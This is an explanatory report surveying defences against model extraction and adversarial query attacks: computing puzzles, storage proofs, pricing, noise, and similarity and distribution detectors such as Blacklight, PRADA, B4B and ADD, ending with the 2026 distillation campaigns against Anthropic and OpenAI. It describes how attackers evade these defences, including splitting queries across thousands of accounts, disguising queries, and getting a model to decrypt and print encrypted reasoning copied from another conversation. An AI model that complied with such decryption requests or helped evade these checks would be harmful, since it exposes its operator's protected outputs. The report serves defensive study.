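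A puzzle that requires a fixed number of tries takes less time on a faster machine. The researchers' 47-minute puzzle required about a billion tries, and their Python program made some 380,000 a second. Graphics cards can make a billion tries a second with simple hash functions. At that rate, the puzzle would take about one second, and all the puzzles in the 24-hour Knockoff attack would take roughly half a minute.

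The operator could respond by adding 11 zero bits to every puzzle, making it about 2,000 times harder. But that would raise an ordinary CIFAR-10 user's average puzzle time from four milliseconds per query to about eight seconds. Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge the advantage of powerful hardware and list as an open question how to make difficulty independent of hardware.

The researchers describe HashCash as hard to parallelise, although several processors can search different suffixes for the same puzzle. They also cite its inventor, Adam Back, who argued that limiting each puzzle to one processor would add little protection, because an attacker can give separate puzzles to separate machines. An attacker with 100 processors like the researchers' could solve the puzzles in the Knockoff attack in about 14 minutes.

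Weak devices are less of a problem as long as their users stay close to the baseline. On a device 100 times slower than the test machine, a four-millisecond delay would become 0.4 seconds, which most applications could tolerate. But if the same user's puzzles became as hard as Knockoff's, each query would take more than four minutes.

### Many accounts

The researchers first reply to this objection that an attacker who opens several accounts still has to solve a puzzle for every query. But each new account starts with no excess cost, so its first puzzles are easy. Suppose an attack accumulates 930 units of excess cost at a steady rate. Under the exponential formula, the last puzzles on a single account are 1,024 times as hard as the first. If the attacker splits the queries evenly over ten accounts, each accumulates 93 units and its last puzzles are only twice as hard as its first. The total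 work falls by a factor of about 100.

The published times suggest a smaller benefit from splitting queries across accounts. On CIFAR-10, the puzzles given to the Knockoff attack took an average of 2.6 seconds per query over 9,000 queries and 2.9 seconds over 30,000, so the difficulty did not keep doubling. If the experiments capped the difficulty, an attacker would have to leave each account before its puzzles approached the cap to benefit from splitting.

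The second reply is to set each puzzle's difficulty from the current query alone and ignore the user's history. Opening new accounts would not make the puzzles easier. Dziedzic and colleagues left this idea for future work. It would give up the main statistical advantage of a running total, which averages out the differences between individual queries. On CIFAR-10, the average privacy cost was 2.8 per query for the ordinary user and 3.3 for Knockoff. That difference is clear over thousands of queries, but many single honest queries probably have a higher privacy cost than many hostile ones. Setting the difficulty separately for each query would also reveal more about the teachers' vote on it. The clinic would benefit, though, because difficult scans sent last month would not make today's puzzles harder.

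Even without the user's history, calibration still requires votes and a typical user for comparison. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022), a later paper led by Dziedzic, considers encoders, which convert an input into a list of numbers that customers use in their own models. An encoder doesn't choose a class, so there are no votes to count and no class probabilities from which to calculate entropy. Customers may also send almost any kind of image for their own purposes, so the operator has no typical user to compare them with. The paper concludes that a small puzzle could still prevent floods of requests, but its difficulty would be hard to calibrate.

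### Waiting or storing instead of computing

Solving the puzzles uses electricity on calculations that have no other purpose. Dziedzic and colleagues reply that ordinary users do little extra work, and suggest proof of elapsed time as an alternative. The user's processor has to remain occupied for a set period without calculating anything, and secure instructions in the chip certify that it did. A faster processor doesn't shorten the wait. An attacker would need more machines to wait for more answers at once, which isn't the case when the server imposes the delay. However, every customer needs a suitable chip or has to rent one from a cloud provider.

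Fukuda (2023), in *Proof of Spacetime as a Defensive Technique Against Model Extraction Attacks*, proposed making users store data. The user fills some storage with hashed data, which takes a short burst of computing, and has to keep it there for a set time. To prove they have kept it, the user combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until a single hash remains. The server checks the calculation. The more suspicious a user seems, the longer they have to keep the data.

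Fukuda compared this with hash puzzles on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using 5,000 queries for each user:

| User | Defence | Seconds per query | Electricity (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Hash puzzle | 9.6 | 2.40 |
| Ordinary | Storage | 6.1 | 1.75 |
| Knockoff | Hash puzzle | 59.9 | 9.36 |
| Knockoff | Storage | 72.2 | 8.44 |
| Copycat | Hash puzzle | 74.8 | 11.52 |
| Copycat | Storage | 71.7 | 8.13 |

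Averaged over the two attacks, the storage method used 21% less electricity than the puzzles and took 7% longer. For the ordinary user, it used 27% less electricity and took 36% less time. The measurements include the 60 watts that the computer used when idle. Excluding that, the storage method used about half as much electricity as the puzzles in the attacks.

Fukuda's hash puzzles slowed attackers relative to ordinary users much less than those in the original paper. The attackers took about seven times as long as the ordinary user, who waited nearly ten seconds for each answer. In the original experiments, a CIFAR-10 Knockoff attack took 131 times as long as the same number of ordinary queries, and the ordinary user waited about 0.02 seconds per query. The comparison shows how much these delays depend on calibration, even with the same type of model and the same attack.

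Neither method cost attackers much money. At Fukuda's price of 31 yen per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for the Knockoff attack with hash puzzles cost 290 yen, or about two dollars. Storage was even cheaper, at an assumed price equivalent to about 22 yen per terabyte per day, so needing separate storage would hardly discourage someone with many accounts. Fukuda suggests keeping the data in main memory, which is scarcer.

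### Charging money

In their blog post, Dziedzic and colleagues mention a simpler substitute, charging more money for queries with a higher privacy cost. Like the entropy-based charge in the earlier worked example, this wastes no energy and gives no advantage to customers with fast processors. But customers cannot verify the charge without access to the training data, and the operator earns more by overestimating the privacy cost.

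How well prices deter copying depends on what the labels would cost elsewhere. Shafran and colleagues estimate that having people label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost about $2,400, or four cents each. They calculate that DataFree's 20 million queries would cost more than that at any price above 0.012 cents per query. At Google's minimum 2016 price of 0.05 cents per query, DataFree would have cost $10,000 without any surcharge.

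At the same price, the Knockoff attack with 30,000 queries would have cost $15. If the charge had risen by a factor of 174, as the puzzle time did, the attack would have cost about $2,600. That is slightly more than labelling the whole dataset, so a calibrated price could deter attackers of this kind.

It would do little against MixMatch, whose 8,000 queries would have cost $4 and drawn no larger a surcharge than an ordinary user's. Human labels for the same images would have cost $320. To remove the attacker's saving, the operator would have had to charge every customer four cents per query, 80 times the 2016 price. Shafran and colleagues note that labels for medical data are likely to cost more, so copying a medical model could still be worthwhile at prices that would deter copying a classifier of everyday photographs.

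### Making attackers repeat their queries

Adding noise to the answers can also make a model harder to copy, and it works against attackers who have in-distribution images. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to the logits returned to suspicious accounts. It scales the noise to the model's median margin, here the gap between the top two logits, so that the operator can choose how much accuracy a flagged account loses.

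An attacker can send the same query M times and average the answers, which divides the variance of the noise by M. In one test, the attacker had 25,000 images from the same collection as the training data, and the operator set the noise so that the service kept about three-quarters of its accuracy. The attacker's copy of the model was right 50.0% of the time with one query per image, 56.9% with four and 60.4% with 16. Without the defence it reached 60.5%, so a full-quality copy took about 16 times as many queries. When the service always added the same noise to the same image, 16 repetitions gave only 50.3%, although the attacker could still average over slightly altered versions of each image.

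The puzzles' main advantage is that they leave every answer intact, and this defence gives that up. At the same setting, the noise changed 43% of all labels on CIFAR-100 and 73% of those for the fifth of images with the smallest margins. Wang and colleagues also rely on a separate detector to choose the accounts, and acknowledge that heavy legitimate use and copying spread over many accounts can look alike in volume and content.

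## Measuring how clustered or spread out an account's queries are

An operator who wants to apply noise, delays or charges only to suspicious accounts first has to find them, and the confidence of a single answer is weak evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of an honest user's answers have low confidence, compared with 60% of an attacker's. One low-confidence answer triples the odds that an account belongs to an attacker, but if only one account in 10,000 does, those odds are still about 3 to 10,000. If 30 of an account's 50 answers have low confidence, the odds rise by a factor of about 200 million (3³⁰ × 0.5²⁰), to nearly 20,000 to one in favour of an attack.

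That calculation assumes all honest users are alike, but the clinic with difficult scans might also get 30 low-confidence answers out of 50. *HODA* (2021) uses more of the series by comparing a histogram of a user's query difficulty with one for ordinary users.

Many other detectors ignore confidence and compare an account's queries with one another. Evasion searches produce unusually similar queries, because most are small variations on one image. Extraction queries tend to be unusually spread out, because the copied model has to work across the original's whole range of inputs.

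### Counting near neighbours

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector for evasion searches against image classifiers that return only labels. The service records each account's recent queries. When a new query arrives, the service finds the 50 most similar queries in the account's record and calculates their average distance from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the service cancels the account.

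An attacker could easily manipulate distances between raw pixels. Brightening every pixel of a small colour photograph by 5% of the full range barely changes its appearance but moves it 2.77 units (0.05 × √3,072), more than 80 times the typical distance between neighbouring queries in one of the attacks. The researchers therefore trained a small neural network, called a similarity encoder, to convert each image into 256 numbers. They trained it to produce similar numbers for an image and a rotated, shifted or brightened version of it, and numbers at least a set distance apart for unrelated images. The service stores only these numbers.

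Chen and colleagues measured an attack's difficulty by the number of accounts it used up, assuming that each new account requires something from the attacker, such as a fee or a valid phone number or credit card. On CIFAR-10, an attack that follows the decision boundary took 14,720 queries on average and used up 288 accounts. Another attack, which estimates the model's slope from labels, took 325,200 queries and used up 6,377 accounts.

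Both results come to 51 queries per account. The detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison, so it caught these attacks almost as soon as it could. Yuan and colleagues allowed 500 to 5,000 queries per search in their 2026 tests. At 51 queries per account, a search of that size would use up 10 to 98 accounts. That would be a serious obstacle if each account needed a new credit card, but not if an email address were enough.

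Attackers who disguised their queries lost fewer accounts. Those using the most effective disguise succeeded 76% of the time and lost 97 accounts per altered image. They would have lost only 12 against a detector that compared raw pixels.

The detector's false-positive rate is measured per query, but a single alarm is enough to cancel an account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of the 50,000 training images if someone sent them all in random order. An honest customer who sent a similar collection could therefore expect about 50 false alarms. The researchers note that a lower rate may be necessary in practice.

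### Fingerprints shared across accounts

Cancelling accounts achieves little if attackers can easily replace them. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) instead compares each query with recent queries from every account and rejects only the queries that match. An honest user flagged by mistake therefore loses one answer but keeps the account.

Blacklight reduces each image to a fingerprint. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear, and lays them out in a single row. A small colour photograph gives 3,072 values. Blacklight then combines every run of 20 neighbouring values with a secret random value called a salt and applies a one-way hash. The 50 largest of the resulting 3,053 hashes form the fingerprint. Two nearly identical images share most of their runs and so most of their 50 hashes. If a new fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored one,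 the service rejects the query.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight with five attacks on four image classifiers. It detected every attack, usually within two to seven queries, although the slowest detection took 19 to 48. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries when the service rejected every query Blacklight flagged. The false-positive rate on ordinary test images was below 0.1%.

They also tested the detector of Chen and colleagues, which flagged fewer than 2% of the attack queries. Attackers who carried on after each alarm succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. The percentage flagged is low mostly because the detector clears its record after each alarm and needs 50 new queries before the next, so it can flag at most one query in 51. This comparison leaves out the cost of replacing accounts, which Chen and colleagues relied on.

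Blacklight deletes its fingerprints and changes the salt once a day. An attacker could stop after each rejection and wait for the next reset, but the fastest attack would then take about three years. Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) later showed that Blacklight's method also works for text classification.

Attackers have since adapted to similarity detectors and made them less effective. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that some attacks can bypass Blacklight. The paper adds the model's confidence to the comparison by tracking how its output probabilities change over a series of similar queries. It also discusses a simpler detector that looks for a series with almost equal probabilities for the top two classes. But an attacker who has reached the decision boundary may already be close to success.

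Honest users also send similar images. The same paper gives the example of stills from a security camera, which a similarity detector may flag as an attack. Blacklight's low false-positive rate was measured on separate photographs, which do not represent such customers. All 50 hashes would also match if a customer resent an image after a network failure, or if two customers submitted the same popular picture on the same day.

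A better similarity measure can reduce this problem but not remove it. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of similarity measures. An operator who wants to detect more attacks has to accept more false alarms.

### Testing the distances between queries

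In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) expected the distances between queries sent to copy a model to look unnatural, even if the queries were not close together. Distances between random points in a bounded space approximately follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Many extraction attacks generate synthetic images by changing earlier ones in steps of a fixed size, so the same few distances recur.

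For each new query, PRADA records the distance to the same client's closest earlier query with the same predicted label. After 100 queries, it applies the Shapiro–Wilk test to the recorded distances. The test produces a number W, which is close to 1 for a normal distribution and lower for other shapes. PRADA raises an alarm if W is below a threshold δ.

With δ = 0.96 on handwritten digits, PRADA detected two attacks after 120 and 130 queries. Both had begun with 100 genuine images, so PRADA detected them within 30 queries of the first synthetic image. A third attack, which started with random images, took 5,560 queries to detect, but the attacker learned very little from it. PRADA raised no false alarms.

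PRADA did less well on traffic signs. At δ = 0.87 it again raised no false alarms, but it missed one of the four attacks. Raising δ to 0.94 caught that attack but also caused many false alarms for a simulated driving system, which sent 30 photographs of each sign as the car approached. The distances within each series were small and those between different signs were large, so the combined distances did not form a bell curve. Juuti and colleagues concluded that PRADA might not be reliable in every setting.

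PRADA is also poor at detecting attackers who send natural photographs. *D-ADD* attributes this to PRADA's assumption that a malicious account's queries come from several very different distributions. Knockoff's substitute photographs come from a single collection, so the distances between them can look as natural as those between an honest user's queries.

### Buckets in the space of outputs

*Bucks for Buckets* (B4B), by Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), measures coverage directly, as the 2017 monitor did for decision trees, but works with neural networks. It protects encoders, for which Dziedzic's earlier work had found puzzles hard to calibrate. An encoder returns a list of numbers, called a representation, for each image. Dubiński and colleagues observed that an honest customer usually has one task, such as sorting photographs of clothes, and that the representations for one task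 occupy a small part of the output space. Someone copying the encoder needs representations from all over that space.

B4B divides the output space into 4,096 buckets using locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar representations in the same bucket. In a common form of this method, the operator draws 12 random planes through the space and records which side of each plane a representation falls on, which gives 2¹², or 4,096, possible combinations. With far too many buckets, nearly every query would fill a new one, and the number of filled buckets would measure only how many queries the account had sent, while with too few, even a simple task would fill most of them.

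The service counts the buckets an account has filled and adds random noise to its representations. If E is the filled share, the standard deviation of the noise is

σ = λ × (exp(ln(α/λ) × E/β) − 1),

with λ = 0.000001, α = 1 and β = 0.8. These settings make the noise reach a standard deviation of 1 when 80% of the buckets are full. It roughly doubles with every further four percentage points:

| Buckets filled | Standard deviation of the noise |
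|---|---|
| 10% | 0.000005 |
| 30% | 0.0002 |
| 50% | 0.006 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.18 |
| 80% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 5.6 |

After 50,000 queries, honest users in the experiments had filled less than 30% of the buckets, so they received almost no noise. An attacker who sent images from ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, had filled about 80% after 100,000 queries.

To stop attackers from pooling accounts, B4B also transforms each account's representations differently, for instance by shuffling the numbers or adding constants at random positions. An honest customer can still train a classifier that works about as well as before, because all the representations from one account are transformed in the same way. An attacker with two accounts has to send some of the same images through both and learn to convert one set of representations into the other.

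The table shows how accurately a classifier sorted CIFAR-10 images using the original encoder (for the honest user) or the attacker's copy:

| User | Queries | Accuracy without B4B | Accuracy with B4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | The whole dataset | 90.4% | 90.2% |
| Attacker, ImageNet | 50,000 | 65.2% | 35.7% |
| Attacker, ImageNet | 100,000 | 68.1% | 12.0% |
| Attacker, varied web images | 100,000 | 64.9% | 41.0% |
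| Attacker, two accounts | 50,000 each | – | 39.6% |
| Attacker, six accounts | 16,700 each | – | 26.6% |

A copy made through a single account got worse as the attacker sent more queries, so the best strategy would be to stop early. Opening a second account and sending another 50,000 queries improved the copy by only four points. B4B gave weaker protection on an easier task, sorting photographs of clothes, where copies made under it still reached about 70% accuracy, compared with 89% for a copy made without it.

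Dubiński and colleagues say that ten accounts leave the attacker with no usable data. This depends on the experiment's fixed total of 100,000 queries, which gave each account 10,000, and learning the conversion between two accounts took that many. An attacker who could make 50,000 queries per account would have many left over, although errors in the conversions might still spoil the copy.

The researchers tested B4B only with noise added to the answers. They note that the same measure of coverage could instead determine a price, a delay, a computing puzzle or an amount of disk space to reserve, which would make B4B a throttle.

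### Comparing an account with each class

Account-aware Distribution Discrepancy (ADD) uses a short window of recent queries instead of a lifetime total. *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADD for classifiers and combines it with random false labels to make the full defence, D-ADD.

The detector uses features, the numbers that a classifier computes from an image just before choosing a class. For each class, the operator calculates the mean of the training images' features and their covariance, which describes how the features vary together. These define a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions. The service keeps the features of each account's latest queries, usually 64, groups them by predicted class and calculates the same statistics. For class c, the distance between the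 training distribution (r) and the account's distribution (a) is

d_c = ‖μᵣ − μₐ‖² + tr[Σᵣ + Σₐ − 2(ΣᵣΣₐ)^½],

where μ is a mean, Σ is a covariance matrix and tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature, this is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the training images for a class have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the account's have mean 2 and standard deviation 2, the distance is 4 + 1 = 5.

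The account's score is the average of these distances, weighted by the number of queries in each class. If 48 of the 64 queries fall in a class with a distance of 5 and 16 in a class with a distance of 1, the score is 4. Comparing each class separately protects customers who use only some of the classes. If a customer sends only pictures of cats, their overall mean is very different from that of the training data, but they may match the cat class perfectly. When Mei and colleagues compared only overall distributions, the detector did poorly on such customers.

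The next table shows the share of attack traffic each detector missed when its threshold let 95% of honest traffic through. STL (photographs) and USPS (handwritten digits) come from different sources than the training data, and represent honest customers whose images differ from that data.

| Model | Honest images | Attack images | Missed using maximum softmax probability | Missed by PRADA | Missed by ADD (window) |
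|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 34% | 96% | 0% (8) |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 60% | 70% | 11% (256) |
| Flowers-17 | Flowers-17 | Indoor scenes | 51% | 18% | 0% (32) |
| CIFAR-10 | STL, nine classes | CIFAR-100 | 58% | 49% | 1% (16) |
| MNIST | USPS, ten digits | Clothes | 57% | 100% | 8% (16) |
| MNIST | USPS, three digits | Clothes | 58% | 25% | 14% (16) |

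ADD did much better than single-query confidence in every case. But a threshold that flags 5% of honest traffic is far too strict for a service with few attackers, and these figures do not show how many attacks ADD would miss at a more realistic threshold.

At the threshold used to test the full defence, accuracy for honest users fell by 0.09 percentage points on the CIFAR-100 model and did not fall on the other four. Copies trained on data with 50,000 or more wrong labels did little better than guessing. The defence reduced the accuracy of a Knockoff copy of the CIFAR-10 model from 87.1% to 10.3%, while Adaptive Misinformation reduced it to 77.2%. The honest users in this test sent images from the same datasets as the training data, so the result does not cover customers like those represented by STL and USPS.

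Mei and colleagues assume that honest queries resemble the training data more than an attacker's do, which excludes attackers who have in-distribution images. Splitting queries across multiple accounts is a smaller problem when the service checks a short window of queries than when it checks a lifetime total. Even if the service examined nothing until an account had sent 64 queries, an attacker would need 782 accounts to get 50,000 true answers.

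### Language models and groups of accounts

Recent detectors apply the same idea to text. Several use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the difference between two samples and approaches zero when they come from the same distribution. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021) used it to compare a fixed-length queue of each user's queries with a model's training data. In the thesis *Model Extraction Defense using Modified Variational Autoencoder*, Gupta reported that a similar method needed fewer queries than PRADA to block attacks, including one that used natural images from outside the model's domain.

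*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) applies MMD to windows of traffic to a language model. The detector converts each prompt into numbers that represent its meaning, then compares the window with ordinary traffic. Small shifts in topic add up over the window, even though each prompt may be plausible on its own. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* tests MMD, PRADA and a third detector on batches of 50 prompts, with thresholds set to flag the top 5% of ordinary batches. At that setting, a customer who sent 1,000 prompts a day would trigger about one false alarm a day.

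All of these methods can fail if an attacker splits the queries among enough accounts. *FDINet* (2023) looks for colluding accounts by comparing how far their queries depart from the model's usual domain. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested detection across accounts on real chatbot conversations, treating each anonymised internet address as an account. The simulated extraction campaign used 50 accounts, each sending about as many prompts as a typical user, or about 1,640 a week in total.

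Monitors that examined one account at a time detected the campaign in at most 1% of weeks. Khilar's detectors looked for a group of accounts whose topics differed from normal traffic in the same direction, then compared that group with the most unusual groups from earlier weeks. In a final test on 17 held-out weeks, they detected undisguised campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. When the attacker mixed in ordinary prompts, only one of the three main detectors still worked, catching 50% to 96% of campaigns.

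Attackers made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in these tests, but 50 attacker accounts on a service with 100,000 accounts would be only 0.05%. Khilar found no detector that was both reliable and sensitive when attackers made up 2.5% or less, so the method is not ready for a large service. It could still help an operator who has already linked some of an attacker's accounts through payment or network records. In one test, an operator who knew 30% of the attacker's accounts could find at least 96% of them, but also had to know how many accounts the attacker had.

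### Storage, speed and privacy

The amount of data a method stores depends mainly on whether it keeps every query or only a summary. The final column below estimates the total for a million accounts that have each sent 6,000 queries since the last reset.

| Method | What the service stores | Size | Total for a million accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 256 numbers per query | 512 bytes per query | 3.1 TB |
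| Blacklight | 50 hashes per query | Up to 1,600 bytes per query | 9.6 TB |
| PRADA | Selected images | 1–30 MB per account | 1–30 TB |
| B4B | Which buckets are full | 512 bytes per account, at one bit per bucket | 0.5 GB |
| ADD | Features of the last 64 queries | 64 KB per account | 65 GB |

Storing even the larger histories costs little per customer. Chen and colleagues calculated that a user who sent Google's image service the maximum of 1,800 queries a minute would fill 5.5 GB in 100 hours, which would cost $0.14 a month to store at 2019 prices.

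Search time can be a greater obstacle. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one large image with a million others pixel by pixel. Blacklight looks up matching hashes in a table, which takes a few milliseconds for 100,000 stored images and hardly any longer as the table grows. Chen and colleagues' search time grows in proportion to the number of stored queries. ADD delays each query by less than five milliseconds, however old the account is.

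PRADA's records are the most sensitive because they contain customers' original images. Encodings and hashes reveal less, but anyone who had those records and either the encoder or Blacklight's salt could check whether a customer had sent a particular picture. B4B needs to keep only a list of filled buckets.

Comparing queries across accounts can also leak information about one user's queries to another. If Blacklight rejects a picture that a user has never sent before, the user can infer that someone else sent nearly the same one since the last reset. Khilar raises a similar concern about pooling all users' queries, citing research on side channels, which are unintended ways for a system to leak information.

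### Honest customers with broad traffic

The clinic with difficult scans would do better under B4B than under an entropy charge, because its scans probably occupy a small part of the output space however uncertain the model is about them. A customer with very varied material is more at risk, such as a photo library making its whole collection searchable. After 100,000 varied photographs, it could fill as many buckets as the ImageNet attacker and receive equally noisy representations. Juuti and colleagues had already raised this objection to the 2017 coverage monitor. The honest users in Dubiński and colleagues' tests each had a single task of at most ten classes.

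How much the noise would harm the library's results is unclear because the researchers' figures conflict. They report that noise with a standard deviation of about 0.5, which B4B reaches when 76% of the buckets are full, reduced classifiers to guessing. In a separate comparison, however, constant noise 20 times as large reduced accuracy by between 15% and somewhat over 40%. An operator could avoid this harm by charging for coverage instead, or by raising the limit after checking who the customer is.

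Companies that test language models have the same problem. When Khilar simulated honest users running a standard set of mathematics questions from ten accounts, the three main detectors raised an alarm in 87% to 100% of weeks, about as often as for real extraction. Khilar also proves a limit on any detector that uses only queries. If honest groups that behave exactly like the attackers appear in a fraction π of weeks, a detector with a false-alarm rate of α can catch the attackers in at most α/π of weeks. For example, if the false-alarm rate is 1% and such honest groups appear in 10% of weeks, the detection rate cannot exceed 10%.

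Khilar suggests gathering more evidence by throttling a suspicious group at random times and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this test caught every campaign that reassigned its work. But it also flagged an honest team 82% to 98% of the time when the team's software automatically switched accounts after one slowed down. Running twelve weekly rounds would also take nearly three months.

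## The 2026 distillation campaigns and the limits set against them

Khilar's simulated campaign used 50 accounts, while the campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026 used thousands. At the peak of one reported campaign, each user sent only about four prompts. Both companies banned accounts and closed technical loopholes. Anthropic also set tighter usage limits for persistent offenders and began charging for requests it blocked.

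### Sixteen million exchanges through 24,000 accounts

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models without permission (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It estimated that they had made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made over 13 million of these, mostly about programming and the use of software tools. Moonshot made over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, or to grade answers against set criteria so that the grades could guide another model's training.

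Anthropic traced the campaigns through IP addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It described this evidence but did not publish the records. The company also has a stake in the policy debate, since it supports export controls on advanced chips and presented the campaigns as a reason to keep them.

On average, each account made fewer than 700 exchanges, which a programmer might make in a few weeks of ordinary work. The quota of 1,000 queries a day used in the earlier examples would have made little difference, because 24,000 accounts could have made all 16 million exchanges in 16 hours. A single account would have needed almost 44 years. Even with a quota of 50 a day, the accounts could have finished in 13 days. To stretch the campaigns over a year, Anthropic would have had to limit every customer to fewer than two exchanges a day.

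Individual companies differed widely from this average, however. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts. If it had 900, each made about 3,800 exchanges, and a quota of 50 a day would have stretched its campaign to 76 days. A quota therefore slows a company with few accounts more, but accounts were easy to get. The companies used commercial proxy services that resell access to American models, and whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation prompts with requests from unrelated customers. These requests have the same effect as padding with easy queries, but the other customers pay for them.

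The individual prompts also looked harmless. In one example, the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with real data and complete reasoning. An honest analyst might write the same thing. Anthropic became suspicious because it saw variations of such a prompt tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. If 200 accounts sent 20,000 of them in equal shares, each would have sent only 100.

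How much the copying helped is harder to establish. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to the accusations, calls this the core question. The number of exchanges does not measure the benefit, because one exchange may contain a single sentence and another a long computer program. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which is some evidence that it valued the answers.

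### Further accusations in September

Anthropic returned to the subject in a threat report published on 10 September, which covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Ortutay's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), the company chose notable and novel cases instead of typical ones, so the report cannot show how common any kind of misuse is. A month later, Anthropic summarised the part on distillation in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). It repeated the claim that overseas laboratories had used the method extensively to keep pace with US companies, and accused one of them, Zhipu (also known as Z.AI), of copying the cybersecurity skills of leading American models.

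The same month, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names the three companies in Anthropic's February statement and adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that the six companies extracted billions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

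Some of the advisory's details cannot be right. It says that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. This mistake is a reason to be cautious about the lists of copied models. It does not refute the general accusation, since the agencies may have unpublished evidence for it.

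### Four prompts per user

OpenAI's case involved far fewer prompts and a more specific target. Recent language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, explains that this reasoning can contain information missing from the final answer and can help others reproduce the model's abilities, so OpenAI encrypts it. Without breaking the encryption, the attackers copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to decrypt it and write it out in plain text.

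Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI first saw low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts that fitted the pattern, an average of four each. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign, there were 15,000 suspicious users.

No quota that a customer would accept could stop someone who sends four prompts in two days. Most monitors of individual accounts would also have had too little data, since they need dozens of queries from each account. But each prompt was much more revealing than the data-analyst prompt in Anthropic's example, since few honest customers would ask a model to transcribe encrypted reasoning from another conversation. A check on single requests could therefore have caught these prompts.

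OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its sign-up and infrastructure controls, and expanded its monitoring of networks. It also fixed the bug that let users decrypt one conversation's data in another. The fix works against new accounts as well as old ones because it does not depend on identifying suspicious users. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness in August, after the campaign had ended, and OpenAI says other companies' models have it too.

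OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all of the activity was related. Johnson points out that OpenAI's post gives no technical evidence for the attribution, and the company declined to share more for security reasons. CyberScoop, the news site that published Johnson's article, asked Moonshot for comment, but the article includes no reply.

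### Making copied reasoning useless elsewhere

An experiment by Anthropic suggests why distillers go to this trouble. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the October defences, describes a test of two copies trained on output from Claude Opus 4.8. The copy trained on the model's full reasoning solved 80.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The copy trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8%, or 43 fewer problems. Hiding the full reasoning therefore makes a copy worse, but a distiller can still train a capable one from summaries alone.

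Anthropic's models had a weakness similar to OpenAI's. The service returns Claude's reasoning to the customer as an encrypted "thinking block", and the customer sends the block back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. A customer could edit the conversation before the block to make Claude decrypt the reasoning and print it. To prevent this, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the service checks that the instructions, tools and messages before a block are the same as when Claude produced it, and returns an error if they have changed. Developers can instead have the service drop the block, and Claude then answers without its earlier reasoning.

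On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the check applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Anthropic began with new accounts because it saw the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse there. Distillers therefore had a reason to use older accounts, where they could still edit conversations on these models. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check applies to every account.

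Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also limit who can use a thinking block: only the account that created it, or a linked account, can have Claude read it. If Anthropic bans a distiller's account, a replacement account cannot use the encrypted reasoning that the banned one collected. 许 adds that older models cannot read the reasoning of newer ones, so distillers cannot take that reasoning to an older model with weaker safeguards.

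These restrictions work without a suspicion score, but they still inconvenience honest developers. Some programs shorten a long conversation by rewriting its early parts, and others insert reminders or change the available tools halfway through. Anthropic says such programs may need adjustment, and that dropping the blocks instead can significantly increase the amount of text the model produces, which the developer pays for. A team that moves a conversation to an unlinked account also loses the earlier reasoning and may get a slower, longer response.

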